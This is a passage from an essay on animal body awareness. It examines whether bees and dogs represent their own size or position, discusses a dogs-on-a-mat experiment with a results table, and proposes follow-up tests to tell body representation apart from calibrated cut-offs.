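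The experiment shows that people use eye height as their scale, but someone who stored "my shoulders are a quarter of my eye height" could make the same judgements. It changed what people saw but not their bodies. A change to the body, such as wearing a wide backpack, bears more directly on the question, and Warren says that people may then have to recalibrate.

The answers to the three questions are mixed for the bee. Some state does seem to vary with its wingspan while the gap stays the same, and that state affects how it flies. Whether the state could be wrong about the bee depends on whether it is a stored wingspan or a stored cut-off for gap width. If something widened the wings overnight, a stored wingspan would be false. A stored cut-off would be wrong too, but one could equally say that it was wrong about which gaps are wide enough.

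Researchers could test whether a bee has a single record of its size that several kinds of flight rely on, or a separate cut-off for each kind of opening, by checking whether a correction carries over. They could attach light, stiff extensions to the bee's wings and let it bump its way through vertical slots until it turned at the right width. They could then test it on something it had flown through before but not since the change, such as a ring of leaves or a horizontal slot. If the bee corrected its flight there immediately, the collisions had probably changed a single record. If it had to bump into each kind of opening again, it had separate cut-offs. In the first case, removing the extensions should also cause errors in the same direction at every kind of opening, and it would be reasonable to say that the bee was wrong about its width.

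Existing studies of other animals mostly don't separate awareness of body size from a well-calibrated cut-off for gaps. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (2025) lists snakes, rats, ferrets, crows and dogs that choose openings they can fit through, and calls for cautious interpretation. According to *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception* (2026), researchers take an animal to be aware of its size if it prefers wide gaps, adjusts its body as gaps get narrower and hesitates at small ones. An animal with only a well-calibrated cut-off would also do all three.

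### Dogs on a mat

A dog's own body can also prevent it from carrying out a plan. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* (2021), Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues had owners ask their dogs to hand over a toy while standing on a small mat. In the test, the toy was attached to the mat, so a dog couldn't lift the toy until it stepped off. Toddlers typically start to solve a similar problem with a blanket at 18 to 24 months. The researchers compared the test with three controls. The table gives the number of dogs that left the mat on the first trial.

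| Condition | Dogs that left the mat |
|---|---|
| Toy loose | 5 of 49 |
| Experimenter tugs the mat, no toy to lift | 5 of 49 |
| Toy fixed to the ground | 14 of 32 |
| Toy fixed to the mat | 27 of 32 |

Dogs in the test also left sooner, and more often with the toy still in their mouths. When the toy was fixed to the ground, they tended to let go first, as if they had given up. The difference appeared on the first trial, so the dogs didn't need to learn this behavior during the experiment.

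One worry is that a dog might back off the mat just by pulling, since a toy attached to the mat gives a little and one attached to the ground doesn't. Lenkei and colleagues therefore timed the hind feet separately, because a fixed toy doesn't hold them in place. Over all the trials, the hind feet left the mat sooner in the test, but the difference wasn't significant on first trials alone.

The researchers conclude that the dogs understood that their own bodies were in the way. *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size* goes further and takes the results to mean that dogs have an idea that their bodies have weight. But a dog could step off the mat without either, if it were disposed to move its feet whenever its own pulling makes the ground shift under them. The control in which the experimenter tugged the mat doesn't exclude this, because the dog wasn't pulling anything.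 Telling the two kinds of tug apart is an achievement, but a dog could do it by comparing its movements with what it feels, without representing where it is standing or how heavy it is.

A later paper, *Body awareness in Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)*, reports that these birds too behave differently when their own body is the obstacle, and that the difference appears early. This fits Hegarty's claim that they keep track of their bodies, but the task only concerns the present and doesn't show whether they do so when they imagine a tool.

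The experiment with dogs falls short on the first of the three questions. The researchers varied the task by changing where the toy was attached, but the dog stood on the mat in every condition. To vary the dog's position instead, they could have it stand on a second mat while a sandbag pins down the one with the toy. Whenever the dog pulled, somebody would tug the mat under its feet, so that pulling felt much as it did in the original test. A dog that responds only to the tug would step off, which wouldn't help, while one that uses its own position should stay where it is or try to move the sandbag.

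The experimenters could then mislead the dog about its position by hiding the join between the mats, so that it was standing on the toy's mat but appeared to be on the other one. If it kept pulling at the toy and pawing at the sandbag without stepping off the mat, its mistake would be about where it was.
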